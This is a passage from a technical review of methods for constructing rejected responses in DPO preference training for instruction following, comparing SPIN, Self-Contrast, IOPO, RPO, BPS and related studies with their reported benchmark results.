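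Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic puzzle test stopped improving after roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while competition mathematics scores were still improving when those two began to fall. The developers therefore tuned dataset size along with the learning rate. They also tried nine hand-made mixtures of prompts, because adding prompts from one field didn't reliably improve scores in that field, and adding coding prompts lowered coding scores. For chat, they limited how much the two responses in a pair could differ in length.

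### One pair of models or many

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to the method in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a preference dataset in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, kept the prompts, and replaced all the responses with those of one larger and one smaller model. When Qwen3 4B supplied the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, all six models they trained gained less on IFEval than with the original data, and three of them got worse.

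They repeated the experiment on four of the models with other pairs, including Gemma 2 27B over 9B and OLMo 2 32B over 1B. Finally, they built a dataset from nine models in three tiers of ability, without a judge, in which the chosen response always came from a higher tier than the rejected one. The table gives the change in IFEval, in points:

| Trained model | Many models, with judge | Single pair, average of five | Nine models, no judge |
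|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +9.2 | +2.3 | +6.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +12.1 | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +13.7 | 0.0 | +9.1 |
| Mistral 7B | +3.1 | +1.0 | +2.3 |

Curci and colleagues attribute the poor results of using a single pair of models to stylistic differences between the two. Suppose the larger model uses bold type in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Picking the response with bold type, and guessing at random when both or neither use it, would identify the chosen response 75% of the time. The model being trained can therefore reduce the DPO loss by learning to use bold type. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because it contains the same stylistic differences. When many models contribute, each stylistic habit appears in both chosen and rejected responses.

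The theory is plausible, but the nine-model dataset doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Curci and colleagues sorted the generators into tiers partly by their IFEval scores, so the chosen responses came from models already known to do better on the test that showed the gains. They also tried mixing only the generators from the single-pair experiments. That raised the gain for Gemma 2 2B to 8.0 points, but the other three models gained only 2.0, 0.1 and 0.6, no better than with an average single pair. For those three, the improvement from the nine-model dataset probably depended more on which models were added than on how many there were.

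The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they trained different models and none of the five pairs was Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the one that had worked best for Geng and colleagues. Single pairs were also sensitive to the learning rate. Rates that suited the judged data often damaged models trained on a single pair, and Curci and colleagues had to search down to a hundredth of their highest rate. Without such a search, a developer could easily blame the data for poor results caused by the learning rate.

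## The trained model's own answers as the rejected side

A smaller model doesn't necessarily make the same mistakes as the model being trained. Sampling the rejected responses from the trained model itself removes this mismatch, but some of those responses will be good, especially after SFT. A developer can accept this and reject every response, reject only those that differ most from the dataset's responses, or have a judge score several responses and reject the worst.

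### Rejecting every answer

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, took the simplest approach, with a method called SPIN. It needs only an SFT dataset and a model that has already trained on it. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model answers the dataset's prompts.
2. Every prompt becomes a preference pair, with the dataset's answer as the chosen response and the model's answer as the rejected one.
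3. The model trains on these pairs with what is in effect the DPO loss. The version that wrote the rejected responses serves as the reference model.

The newly trained model then writes the rejected responses for the next round. Nobody scores or compares any answers.

Chen and colleagues started from a Mistral 7B model trained with SFT on UltraChat, a collection of chatbot dialogues, and used 50,000 prompts from that collection. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's pairs, which doubled the data. OpenAI's models produced the UltraChat dialogues, including the chosen answers, which Chen and colleagues call human. The experiment therefore compared a small model's answers with those of stronger models.

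Over four rounds of SPIN, the average score on six tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32. The score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored from 1 to 10 by an LLM judge, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Two more epochs of SFT on the full dataset improved the six-test average by no more than about 1%. DPO on 62,000 pairs with GPT-4 ratings did about as well as one round of SPIN but worse than two rounds.

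The comparison with further SFT matters most here, because both methods used good answers from the same dataset and SPIN evidently got more out of them. However, none of the tests measures whether a model follows the constraints in a prompt.

### Where SPIN stops

SPIN stops changing the model once the model's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the pair "$a$ over $b$" is then as common as "$b$ over $a$", so the loss is lowest if the model doesn't change. Chen and colleagues prove this, and also that training can still make progress at any other point with a suitable β.

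The formula for the best DPO policy shows how the model gets there. In SPIN, the rejected responses come from the reference model, so the formula becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model at the start of a round and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the dataset's answers. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The dataset gives answer A 60% of the time, and the model starts at 50%. If every round reached the lowest possible loss, the model's probability of giving A would develop as follows:

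| β | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

With β = 1, the model matches the dataset after one round. With β = 0.5, it overshoots, and the next round returns it to where it began. Smaller values would produce ever wider swings, although real training stops long before it reaches the lowest loss. Chen and colleagues note that a larger β makes training more stable as the model approaches the data.

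SPIN's stopping point, where the model's answers match the dataset's, also limits how good the model can become, because the dataset's answers never improve. The SPIN paper acknowledges this limit. SFT trains toward the same distribution, and Pan and colleagues prove that DPO with fixed chosen responses and on-policy rejected ones approximates SFT. SPIN's lead over further SFT therefore probably comes from how the model changes during training, which may include some overshooting, rather than from a better target.

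### Rejecting only dissimilar answers

Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, object that SPIN ignores the many good answers among its rejected ones. Their method, Self-Contrast, samples 32 answers to each prompt from the SFT model. It uses embeddings to rank the samples by similarity in meaning to the dataset's answer, discards the most similar ones because they may be good, and draws the rejected responses at random from the rest.

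Liu and colleagues used a reward model to estimate what share of rejected responses were worse than the dataset's answer. A stricter filter raised this share, but beyond a certain point the trained model got worse, because the remaining responses were often irrelevant or too easy to tell apart from the good answer. They kept the least similar 25% of responses for general prompts and 75% for a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

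For instruction following, the filter has a weakness that the study doesn't test. If a prompt asks for two bullet points and the model writes three with the same content, its answer means almost the same as a correct one. The filter would probably discard it as too similar, even though this kind of near miss would teach the model to write the number of points requested. The filter might well keep an unusual but correct answer as a rejected response.

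### Many negatives for one good answer

Self-Contrast can also pair the same chosen response with up to 16 rejected ones. The argument is that good answers to a prompt resemble each other, so one represents them fairly well, while bad answers differ in so many ways that one gives little information about the rest.

Liu and colleagues express this through the noise in the gradient. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the standard deviations of the chosen and rejected parts of the gradient. If the two parts are uncorrelated, one chosen response with $m$ rejected ones gives a variance of

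$$\sigma_1^2 + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{m}$$

while $l$ separate pairs give $(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/l$. If the rejected part is three times as variable as the chosen part, 16 negatives reduce the noise as much as 6.4 separate pairs would. No number of negatives could do better than 10 pairs, because the noise from the single chosen response remains. The calculation also assumes that every negative really is worse.

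The experiments used Mistral 7B with prompts from UltraChat and from Nectar, a dataset in which each prompt has seven ranked answers:

| Training | MT-Bench, UltraChat | MT-Bench, Nectar | Six tests, UltraChat | Six tests, Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.90 | 6.78 | 58.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on existing preference data | 6.64 | 7.22 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| SPIN, one round | 6.55 | 7.06 | 59.1 | 63.3 |
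| Self-Contrast, 1 negative | 6.75 | 7.28 | 58.9 | 63.4 |
| Self-Contrast, 8 negatives | 6.88 | 7.39 | 59.2 | 64.0 |
| Self-Contrast, 16 negatives | 6.87 | 7.41 | 59.0 | 63.3 |

The Nectar results give the fairest comparison with standard DPO because both methods used the top-ranked answer as the chosen response, whereas on UltraChat the DPO baseline used different data. With one negative per prompt, Self-Contrast led DPO by only 0.06 points on MT-Bench. Using eight negatives increased the lead to 0.17 but also gave the model eight times as many pairs. The filter itself added about 0.2 points, the difference between SPIN and Self-Contrast with one negative.

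Extra negatives are easy to produce, since the model writes them itself. Liu and colleagues found that adding them did about as well on MT-Bench as tripling the number of judged pairs in standard DPO. The gains over SFT are harder to interpret, because the SFT model received no further training on the chosen responses. They also did not test instructions with verifiable constraints.

### Scoring the samples

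The remaining design drops the dataset's answer and takes both responses from the model. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a recent example in detail. LLM-jp-4 is a family of open Japanese models that reason before they answer, with versions of 8 and 32 billion parameters. For each version, the developers built the preference data separately:

1. The SFT model wrote four answers to each prompt, most of which came from the SFT data.
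2. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 10. For prompts about safety, it used a scale from 1 to 5.
3. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. If several answers tied for lowest, up to two of them could serve as rejected responses.
4. The developers kept a helpfulness pair only if the best score was above 6 and the gap at least 2. For safety, the best score had to be above 3 and the gap at least 1.
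5. They removed pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

This left 154,561 pairs for the 8B model and 144,131 for the larger one. Training ran for two epochs with β = 0.5.

The minimum gap guards against the failure that Razin and colleagues found, where most pairs consisted of two refusals. It also means good models yield fewer pairs. On one set of mathematics problems, the 8B model produced 2,251 pairs when it reasoned briefly and 478 when it reasoned at length. If the developers sampled similar numbers of prompts in both settings, the drop is probably because longer reasoning made all four answers about equally good.

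The effect of DPO is unknown because the LLM-jp-4 developers tested only the finished models, not the SFT models that DPO started from. The 8B model scored 7.79 on the English MT-Bench with medium reasoning effort, but any part of that could come from earlier training. The developers also didn't report results on IFEval or a similar benchmark. Several thousand pairs came from prompts designed for instruction following, but the judge scored answers on usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity. An answer with three excellent bullet points when the prompt asked for two could still score well on most of these.

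### Why a model's own mistakes should help more

A useful rejected answer is a bad one that the model is likely to give, and answers sampled from the model are usually likely without any further check. If a model exceeds a word limit in 30% of its answers, about 30% of its samples will show that fault, in the model's own wording. Once training makes the fault rare, it disappears from fresh samples. Training on a fixed dataset, however, keeps lowering the probability of answers that the model has stopped giving, which can cause squeezing.

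Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when training on the model's own responses matters. In one task, the best response was the shortest possible one, which the SFT model was unlikely to write. In another, the best response was the average length of responses in the training data, a length the model already tended to produce. They compared SFT on the chosen responses, DPO on fixed pairs, and on-policy DPO, which repeatedly samples new responses, ranks them with a reward model and trains on the resulting pairs.

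When short responses were best, DPO on fixed pairs clearly beat SFT, and on-policy DPO learned faster and did better still. When average length was best, all the methods performed about the same. The benefit of on-policy negatives thus depends on how much the model's behavior has to change. They may add little if a model already meets most word limits, but could help a lot if it usually misses them.

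Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to how each loss shifts probability. SFT trains the model to cover all the good responses in the data. A loss that lowers the probability of some responses shifts that probability mainly to responses that were already likely, so the model concentrates on a few of them more quickly. This is the squeezing effect again, except that here the likely responses are good ones.

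The study's evidence supports the LLM-jp-4 design better than it supports SPIN. On-policy DPO took both responses from the model and used a reward model to decide which was worse. It also drew new samples throughout training, while LLM-jp-4 and Self-Contrast sample once and SPIN samples once per round. In the study, training on older samples slowed learning in the tasks where on-policy sampling mattered. The on-policy DPO results come from these length tasks and an even simpler toy problem, so they are weak evidence about ordinary prompts.

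Nor do negatives have to come from the trained model, since a larger model's errors worked slightly better in the SeaPO experiments.

### Wrong solutions and wrong steps

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, so a developer knows which of the model's own solutions failed. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write new problems with solutions. They trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B on these with SFT, then sampled wrong solutions from the SFT models to use as the rejected responses in DPO. They report that DPO reached an accuracy that SFT would need about eight times as many synthetic problems to match.

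Eight times the data reduces the error rate by much less than a factor of eight. On the fitted curves for SFT, the error rate is proportional to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on the harder MATH benchmark, where $D$ is the number of problems. Eight times the data therefore multiplies the error rate by 0.73 on GSM8K and 0.90 on MATH. A model that failed 30% of the problems would then fail about 22% on GSM8K or 27% on MATH.

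The claim also holds only for a special kind of negative. When Setlur and colleagues paired a correct solution with a complete wrong one, DPO didn't improve on SFT, even after they tuned β. The gain came from per-step DPO, which cuts off the wrong solution where it fails. One GSM8K problem shows how this works. Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents twice as much, so she still needs $5. A wrong solution might run as follows, with invented figures for the chance of still reaching the right answer after each step:

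| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Betty has half of 100, which is 50. | 0.9 |
| Her grandparents give her 2 × 15 = 30. | 0.9 |
| She now has 50 + 30 = 80, so she needs 20. | 0 |
| The answer is 20. | 0 |

To estimate these chances, the SFT model writes several continuations from each step and a program checks their answers. The rejected response ends at the first step with the lowest chance, here the third. A step's advantage is the change in the chance of success from the step before it, here 0 for the second step and −0.9 for the third.

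Training with DPO on a pair of complete solutions makes every step in the wrong solution less likely, including correct arithmetic, and every step in the right solution more likely, including irrelevant ones. Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO can give each step appropriate credit if the two responses share their opening, differ only in the next step, and the better next step is drawn according to its advantage. DPO then has the same best policy as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage. Their practical method only approximates this because the rejected response still includes the correct steps before the mistake.

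Later work had better results with ordinary pairs, which raised mathematics scores in experiments by both Xu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues. Complete wrong solutions can therefore be useful, but a wrong final answer alone does not reliably show which parts of a solution training should discourage.

### When the model's answer is just as good

Most prompts have no final answer to check, and the model's answer may be as good as the dataset's or better. In one example that Chen and colleagues published, the prompt is about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer includes a disclaimer about lacking current data and gives buses as historically the most popular choice. Before SPIN, the model's answer was 55% by car, 23% by public transport, 12% by bike and 10% on foot. Rejecting this answer might teach the model not to invent statistics, but it might also teach it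 something false, because in most English cities outside London more people commute by car than by bus.

After one round, the model answered that it had no recent statistics but that public transport was the most popular choice, and it also mentioned cycling, cars and taxis. This is about as good as the dataset's answer and more detailed, but SPIN's next round would still use it as the rejected response. The most visible remaining differences are that the dataset's answer is shorter and names buses, so the pair mostly teaches the model to be brief and to sound like the dataset.

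The formula for a SPIN round shows how far this can go. Suppose that the model's habits vary independently of each other, that β = 0.5, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss:

| Habit | Model before | Dataset | Model after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens by restating the question | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Obeys the instruction, dataset equally good | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Obeys the instruction, dataset worse | 95% | 90% | 81% |

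If the model's answers and the dataset's answers follow instructions equally well, training changes only the model's style, and pushes it past the style of the dataset. If the dataset's answers are worse, the trained model follows instructions less well than either the original model or the dataset's answers. Real training would shift the model less, but in the same direction.

Self-Contrast reduces the risk of rejecting a good answer by discarding answers similar to the dataset's, but it can still reject a good answer with different content. A judge can catch more of these cases, and some developers swap the two answers when the rejected one turns out to be correct. A model's good answers can also be used as chosen responses, as when Llama 3.1 8B learned to prefer its own answers to a weaker model's. For verifiable constraints, a developer can run the same check on both answers and keep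 only the pairs in which the dataset's answer passes and the model's fails.

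## Answers that break the constraints of the instruction

The rejected responses that most directly target instruction following are fluent answers that miss a requirement stated in the prompt. A developer can sample answers and keep those that fail an automated check, or have a model answer an altered instruction and pair that answer with the original instruction. Annotators can also build such pairs by hand, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did for a model with 1.9 billion parameters in *Index SLM Technical Report*. They saw a modest gain in an in-house test.

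### Sampling answers and checking them

A developer needs a check for each constraint to find the failed answers among the samples, and a language model can write these checks. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, a model writes a small function for every constraint in a prompt. If the function raises an error or passes fewer than five of six test cases, the model writes a new one. A language model also writes the test cases, so the function and its tests can contain the same misreading of a constraint.

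It matters which of the two responses the program checks. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on the Tülu 3 models, describes a dataset made by adding IFEval's types of constraint to existing prompts. GPT-4o rated answers from several models for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and the developers used the average ratings to pick the chosen and rejected answers. From more than 66,000 pairs, they kept the roughly 26,000 whose chosen response passed the constraint checks. Adding these pairs to the training data raised the IFEval score by only 1 point, possibly because the filter did not check the rejected responses. Some of those may also have met the constraints but scored lower on honesty or helpfulness.

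### Answering a different instruction

Another Tülu 3 dataset, Persona IF, worked better. The developers began with SFT examples, each with a prompt, its constraints and a good response. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint, so that an answer to the new prompt would no longer satisfy the original. That answer became the rejected response. The 19,890 pairs clearly raised the IFEval score and barely lowered the average of all tests. The developers used them for the 8B model but not the 70B one. They didn't compare the pairs with more SFT on the same good responses.

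The construction is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a prompt asks for exactly two bullet points and the word "pollination", and the model writes three:

| | Forward pair | Reversed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Why do people keep bees? Use exactly **two** bullet points and the word "pollination". | Why do people keep bees? Use exactly **three** bullet points and the word "pollination". |
| Chosen | • Bees make honey and wax. • Their pollination improves harvests. | • Bees make honey. • Bees make wax. • Their pollination improves harvests. |
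| Rejected | • Bees make honey. • Bees make wax. • Their pollination improves harvests. | • Bees make honey and wax. • Their pollination improves harvests. |

Persona IF contains only forward pairs. A reversed pair keeps the same two answers but changes the prompt and swaps the labels. It is just as valid, provided the new prompt excludes the original good answer. A prompt asking for "at least two bullet points" would allow both answers, leaving no reason to prefer either.

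With the forward pair alone, the model can reduce the loss by making three-bullet answers less likely whatever the prompt says. Adding the reversed pair removes that shortcut. Suppose training shifts the two answers in the same way under both prompts, and let $d$ be the log-ratio of the two-bullet answer minus that of the three-bullet answer. The combined loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta d) - \log\sigma(-\beta d)$$

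which is lowest at $d = 0$, where training began. To do better, the model has to make its preference depend on the number in the prompt.

### One text and a corrupted instruction

An earlier approach kept the answer fixed and changed only the instruction. *Suri* (Pham, Sun and Iyyer, 2024) collected 20,000 long human-written texts, such as blog posts and parts of novels. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an instruction for each text, with about ten constraints that the text satisfied. It then edited the constraints slightly so that the text violated them.

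Their training method, I-ORPO, needs no rejected response. For a text $y$, its correct instruction $x$ and the corrupted instruction $x'$, the loss is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y\mid x')}\right)$$

where the odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$ and λ is 0.4. The first term is the SFT loss, and the second makes the text more probable under the correct instruction than under the corrupted one.

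After this training, Mistral 7B was very good at telling the two instructions apart. With one constraint per instruction, it gave the text a higher probability under the correct instruction in 98.4% of cases, compared with 81.2% after SFT and 62.5% before training. But it was hardly better at obeying constraints when it wrote texts of several thousand words itself. Human annotators found that it satisfied 68% of the constraints, compared with 67% for the SFT model, although they preferred its texts for coherence in 72% of comparisons.

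### Two instructions and two answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, trained jointly on pairs of instructions in which each instruction's answer is wrong for the other. They started with an instruction $x_1$ and an answer $y_1$ that met all its constraints. Qwen2-72B-Instruct added, removed or revised constraints to produce an instruction $x_2$ that $y_1$ would break, then wrote a suitable answer $y_2$.

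The IOPO loss compares the two matched combinations with the two mismatched ones. Zhang and colleagues write it as a mixture of comparisons between answers and comparisons between instructions, but the terms combine into something simpler:

$$\ell_{\text{IOPO}} = -\log\sigma(m_1 + m_2)$$

Here $m_1$ is the DPO margin for preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ under $x_1$, and $m_2$ is the margin for preferring $y_2$ to $y_1$ under $x_2$. Plain DPO on the forward and reversed pairs would apply the loss to each margin separately. In IOPO, a large margin on one pair can make up for a wrong ranking on the other. With margins of 5 and −2, for example, the IOPO loss is 0.05, while the two DPO losses add up to 2.13.

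The experiments help to separate the effect of this loss from the effect of the data. The table shows prompt-level strict accuracy on IFEval:

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (instruct model) | 51.6 | 74.3 |
| SFT on good answers | 52.3 | 71.0 |
| DPO, with worse answers written on request | 52.7 | 71.5 |
| Both directions, comparing answers only | 56.7 | 77.9 |
| IOPO | 59.9 | 78.2 |

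For the DPO run in the third row, Qwen2-72B-Instruct rewrote each good answer with the aim of making it follow the constraints less well. These negatives helped very little, and Llama ended below its starting score. The run in the fourth row instead used good answers to a neighbouring instruction as negatives, so that each answer was preferred for its own instruction and rejected for the other. This change accounts for 6.4 of IOPO's 6.7-point lead over DPO on Llama, and 4.0 of 7.2 points on Qwen2. Most of the benefit came from how the pairs were constructed, though the fourth-row run also trained on more examples. IOPO needs about twice as much memory as DPO.

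### Changing the instruction to fit an imperfect answer

IOPO requires a fully compliant answer to each instruction, and these answers become scarce as the number of constraints grows. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) sampled five answers per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They could build a pair with a fully compliant chosen response for 59% of prompts with fewer than five constraints, but for only 23% of those with five or more.

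The usual fallback is to prefer the answer that meets more constraints, but this can train the model to break the others. Suppose the bee prompt also requires fewer than 30 words. Answer A has the required two bullets and keyword but runs to 40 words. Answer B has 20 words, but it has three bullets and no keyword. A is preferred because it meets two constraints and B meets one, but training on this pair also rewards breaking the word limit.

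Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO) replaces the limit with "at least 30 words". A now satisfies all three constraints and B satisfies none. The method can also make B the chosen response by reversing the other two constraints instead, so two imperfect answers yield two clean pairs. The loss is

$$\ell_{\text{RPO}} = -\log\sigma(m - \gamma g)$$

where $g$ is the number of constraints on which the answers differ, here 3, and γ is 0.05. The term $\gamma g$ asks for a larger margin when the answers differ more.

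Huang and colleagues trained on five-turn conversations in which a system prompt set the constraints. They tested the models on SysBench, which has the same format, and on the English and Chinese parts of Multi-IF:

| Model | SysBench, DPO | SysBench, RPO | Multi-IF, DPO | Multi-IF, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.53 | 67.12 | 66.66 | 69.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.64 | 77.83 | 75.92 | 78.15 |
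| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.49 | 63.06 | 63.11 | 66.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 75.84 | 76.97 | 76.10 | 78.35 |

RPO scored highest in every comparison. On Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model, it led by 4.6 points on SysBench and 2.5 on Multi-IF. Part of this lead comes from the $\gamma g$ term rather than from reversing constraints, since without that term the leads were 2.9 and 1.5 points. RPO also produced 20,000 pairs where DPO had 5,000, but the extra data can't explain the result. DPO did no better with 20,000 pairs, and RPO still led by 3.7 points on SysBench with 5,000.

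For their KTO baseline, Huang and colleagues deleted the constraints that a good answer fails, whereas RPO reverses them. On Multi-IF, RPO led KTO by only 0.35 points with Llama 3.1 8B, where KTO scored 68.83, but by between 2.5 and 8.0 points with the other three models. Deleting the constraints might therefore work nearly as well as reversing them for some models.

Reversing a constraint correctly can be difficult. In a manual check of 500 reversals, 8.4% were unacceptable, and another 2.4% of the constraints had no opposite, such as "The target audience is high school girls." A typical error turned "end with an exclamation mark" into "end with a period", but an answer ending in a question mark would break both constraints. Some correct reversals are strange requests, such as one that required the topic to be vague so that users would not understand how a rating worked.

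### Writing a prompt that the failed answer satisfies

Wang and colleagues tried to avoid unnatural prompts. Their method, Bidirectional Preference Synthesis (BPS), describes what a failed answer achieved and turns the description into a request that someone might plausibly make. They applied it to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507:

1. The model answered 2,000 prompts from IFBench's training set three times each. Of the 6,000 answers, 3,420 met some but not all of the constraints, and 2,428 of these met at least half.
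2. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote hints about what was wrong, and the small model used them to correct its own answers. This gave 1,443 forward pairs in which the corrected answer met every constraint.
3. Gemini looked for failed answers whose only fault was a mismatch with the prompt, leaving out those with factual errors, unsafe content or missing parts. It wrote new prompts for the suitable ones, which gave 316 candidates.
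4. A separate Gemini judge checked that the failed answer fully satisfied the new prompt and that the corrected one was clearly worse there. It accepted 282 reversed pairs.

Both responses in each pair come from the model being trained. Wang and colleagues had people review 200 held-out cases without seeing the labels. A majority of reviewers agreed with the reversed preference in 99% of cases and found 91% of the new prompts natural.

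They then ran ordinary DPO on the forward pairs alone and on all 1,725 pairs. Two controls used the same number of reversed pairs as BPS. In one, they shuffled the new prompts, so that the answers had nothing to do with the prompt. In the other, they changed the violated constraints mechanically, much as RPO does. The table shows scores after 100 training steps, with IFEval and IFBench averaged over their four accuracies:

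| Test | Untrained | Forward only | Plus shuffled | Plus mechanical | Plus BPS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 87.18 | 87.36 | 88.28 | 88.62 | 90.27 |
| IFBench | 33.63 | 34.39 | 33.16 | 32.61 | 35.46 |
| Multi-IF, first turn | 85.72 | 87.21 | 87.57 | 86.89 | 87.93 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 69.45 | 66.14 | 68.32 | 69.26 | 70.48 |
| Multi-IF, all turns | 77.75 | 76.38 | 77.78 | 78.03 | 79.19 |

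Training on forward pairs alone barely changed the IFEval score and lowered the Multi-IF score. It raised scores on the first turn of a conversation but lowered them on the third turn in all eight languages. After the 282 BPS pairs were added, every score in the table was higher than the untrained model's.

Adding more reversed pairs did not always improve results. There were about 20% as many BPS pairs as forward pairs. When this share was raised to 30%, the IFBench score fell to 32.82, below the score with forward pairs alone.

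### Wrong only for its prompt

The forward pairs seem to have taught the model to avoid certain answers even where they would be right. Wang and colleagues tested this on 146 held-out cases, using the log-ratio per token to see which answer had gained more probability during training. Under the original prompts, the corrected answer had gained more in 99.3% of cases. Under the new prompts, where the failed answer was right, it had gained more in only 6.8%.

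Duplicating 282 forward pairs left this figure at 6.8%. Mechanical reversal raised it to 32.9% and BPS to 62.3%, so even with BPS the model often moved in the wrong direction. The test measures changes from the starting model, which may have strongly favoured the right answer to begin with, so a move in the wrong direction doesn't necessarily mean that the trained model would now write two bullets when asked for three.

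The controls also show that matching prompts account for only part of the difference between forward-only training and BPS. Shuffled prompts can't teach the model when three bullets are appropriate, yet they recovered half of that difference on Multi-IF and about a third on IFEval. Any pair that prefers a failed answer to a corrected one counteracts the general effect of the forward pairs, and this may help when that effect is too strong.

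Forward-only training seems to have run too long. By step 100, the chosen responses had lost probability as well, which is known as likelihood displacement. The model's answers to IFBench prompts had grown from an average of 1,584 tokens to 5,920, compared with 2,565 for BPS. The forward-only dataset was also smaller, so 100 steps covered it about 2.2 times, compared with 1.9 times for the BPS data. When Wang and colleagues tested the forward-only model after 60 steps, it scored 36.22 on IFBench, better than BPS after 100. It still scored only 76.58 on Multi-IF, so stopping earlier would not have removed the damage in later turns.

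### How much one small model can show

BPS probably improves IFEval scores by about one point, not the 2.9 points in the main comparison. When the experiment was repeated with three random seeds, the forward-only model averaged 87.79 and BPS averaged 88.83. None of the three BPS runs reached the 90.27 reported in the main comparison, and the weakest scored slightly below the best forward-only run.

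The Multi-IF result is more convincing because the test is much larger than IFEval and BPS beat forward-only training in 23 of the 24 combinations of language and turn. However, Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs for it. They also didn't train a model with SFT on the corrected answers, so the experiment compares two kinds of preference data but doesn't show whether either works better than SFT.

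They ran smaller tests on two related models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B. For both, BPS beat forward-only training on all four IFBench accuracies, mostly by 1.4 to 4.1 points. With about 300 prompts, sampling error alone is close to 3 points on the prompt-level scores. In a separate experiment on tool calls, forward pairs lowered the overall score on tau-bench, an agent test, from 49.7 to 40.0, and adding reversed pairs raised it to 47.9. As on Multi-IF, the reversed pairs mostly made up for losses that the forward pairs had caused.

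*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* provides evidence from a second model family. The method alters one constraint at a time, trains on pairs in both directions, and checks answers with the functions described earlier. Some altered prompts exclude every valid answer to the original, while others allow some of the same answers. For example, "two or three bullet points" and "three or four bullet points" both allow three. A three-bullet answer can therefore be the chosen response to either prompt, paired with a rejected answer of four bullets for the first prompt or two for the second.

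The table compares DPO on 12,000 such pairs with DPO on two kinds of sampled data. One simply prefers answers that pass the checks to answers that fail. The other comes from AutoIF, an older method in which language models write both new constraints and the code to check them. The scores are the share of prompts with every constraint met:

| Preference data | Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | Qwen2.5-7B, FollowBench | Llama-3.1-8B, IFBench | Llama-3.1-8B, FollowBench |
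|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 50.9 | 22.5 | 51.5 |
| Passing over failing samples | 24.8 | 46.2 | 23.8 | 46.8 |
| AutoIF | 31.3 | 52.5 | 35.7 | 49.3 |
| Altered constraints, both directions | 32.0 | 55.4 | 36.4 | 55.1 |

On IFBench, altering constraints beat AutoIF by only 0.7 points on each model. On FollowBench, the lead was 2.9 and 5.8 points, even though the training data contained only constraints that a program can check and many of FollowBench's constraints can't be checked that way. The altered instructions are also new prompts, so these scores don't isolate the effect of training in both directions, but they make it less likely that the benefit is limited to one small Qwen model.

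## Unintended differences between the two answers

A rejected answer that breaks a constraint usually differs from the chosen one in other ways too. It may be shorter, plainer or in a different model's style. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two complete answers, so training can reduce it through any feature that is more common on one side. In the following pair, the chosen answer is both more accurate and twice as long:

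| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How long does sunlight take to reach the Earth? |
| Chosen (20 words) | About eight minutes. The Sun is roughly 150 million kilometres away, and light covers about 300,000 kilometres in one second. |
| Rejected (10 words) | About eight hours, because the Sun is so far away. |

The label doesn't record why the first answer is better. A model trained on this pair could learn the correct travel time, but it could also learn to give figures or write longer answers.

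A whole dataset can have the same ambiguity. All pairs have equal weight at the start of training, so the first steps favour a feature according to how much more often it appears in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. Suppose the chosen answer is more accurate in 70% of pairs and equally accurate in the rest, and is longer in 80% and shorter in 20%. The push towards accuracy is then 0.7, and the push towards length is nearly as strong, at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

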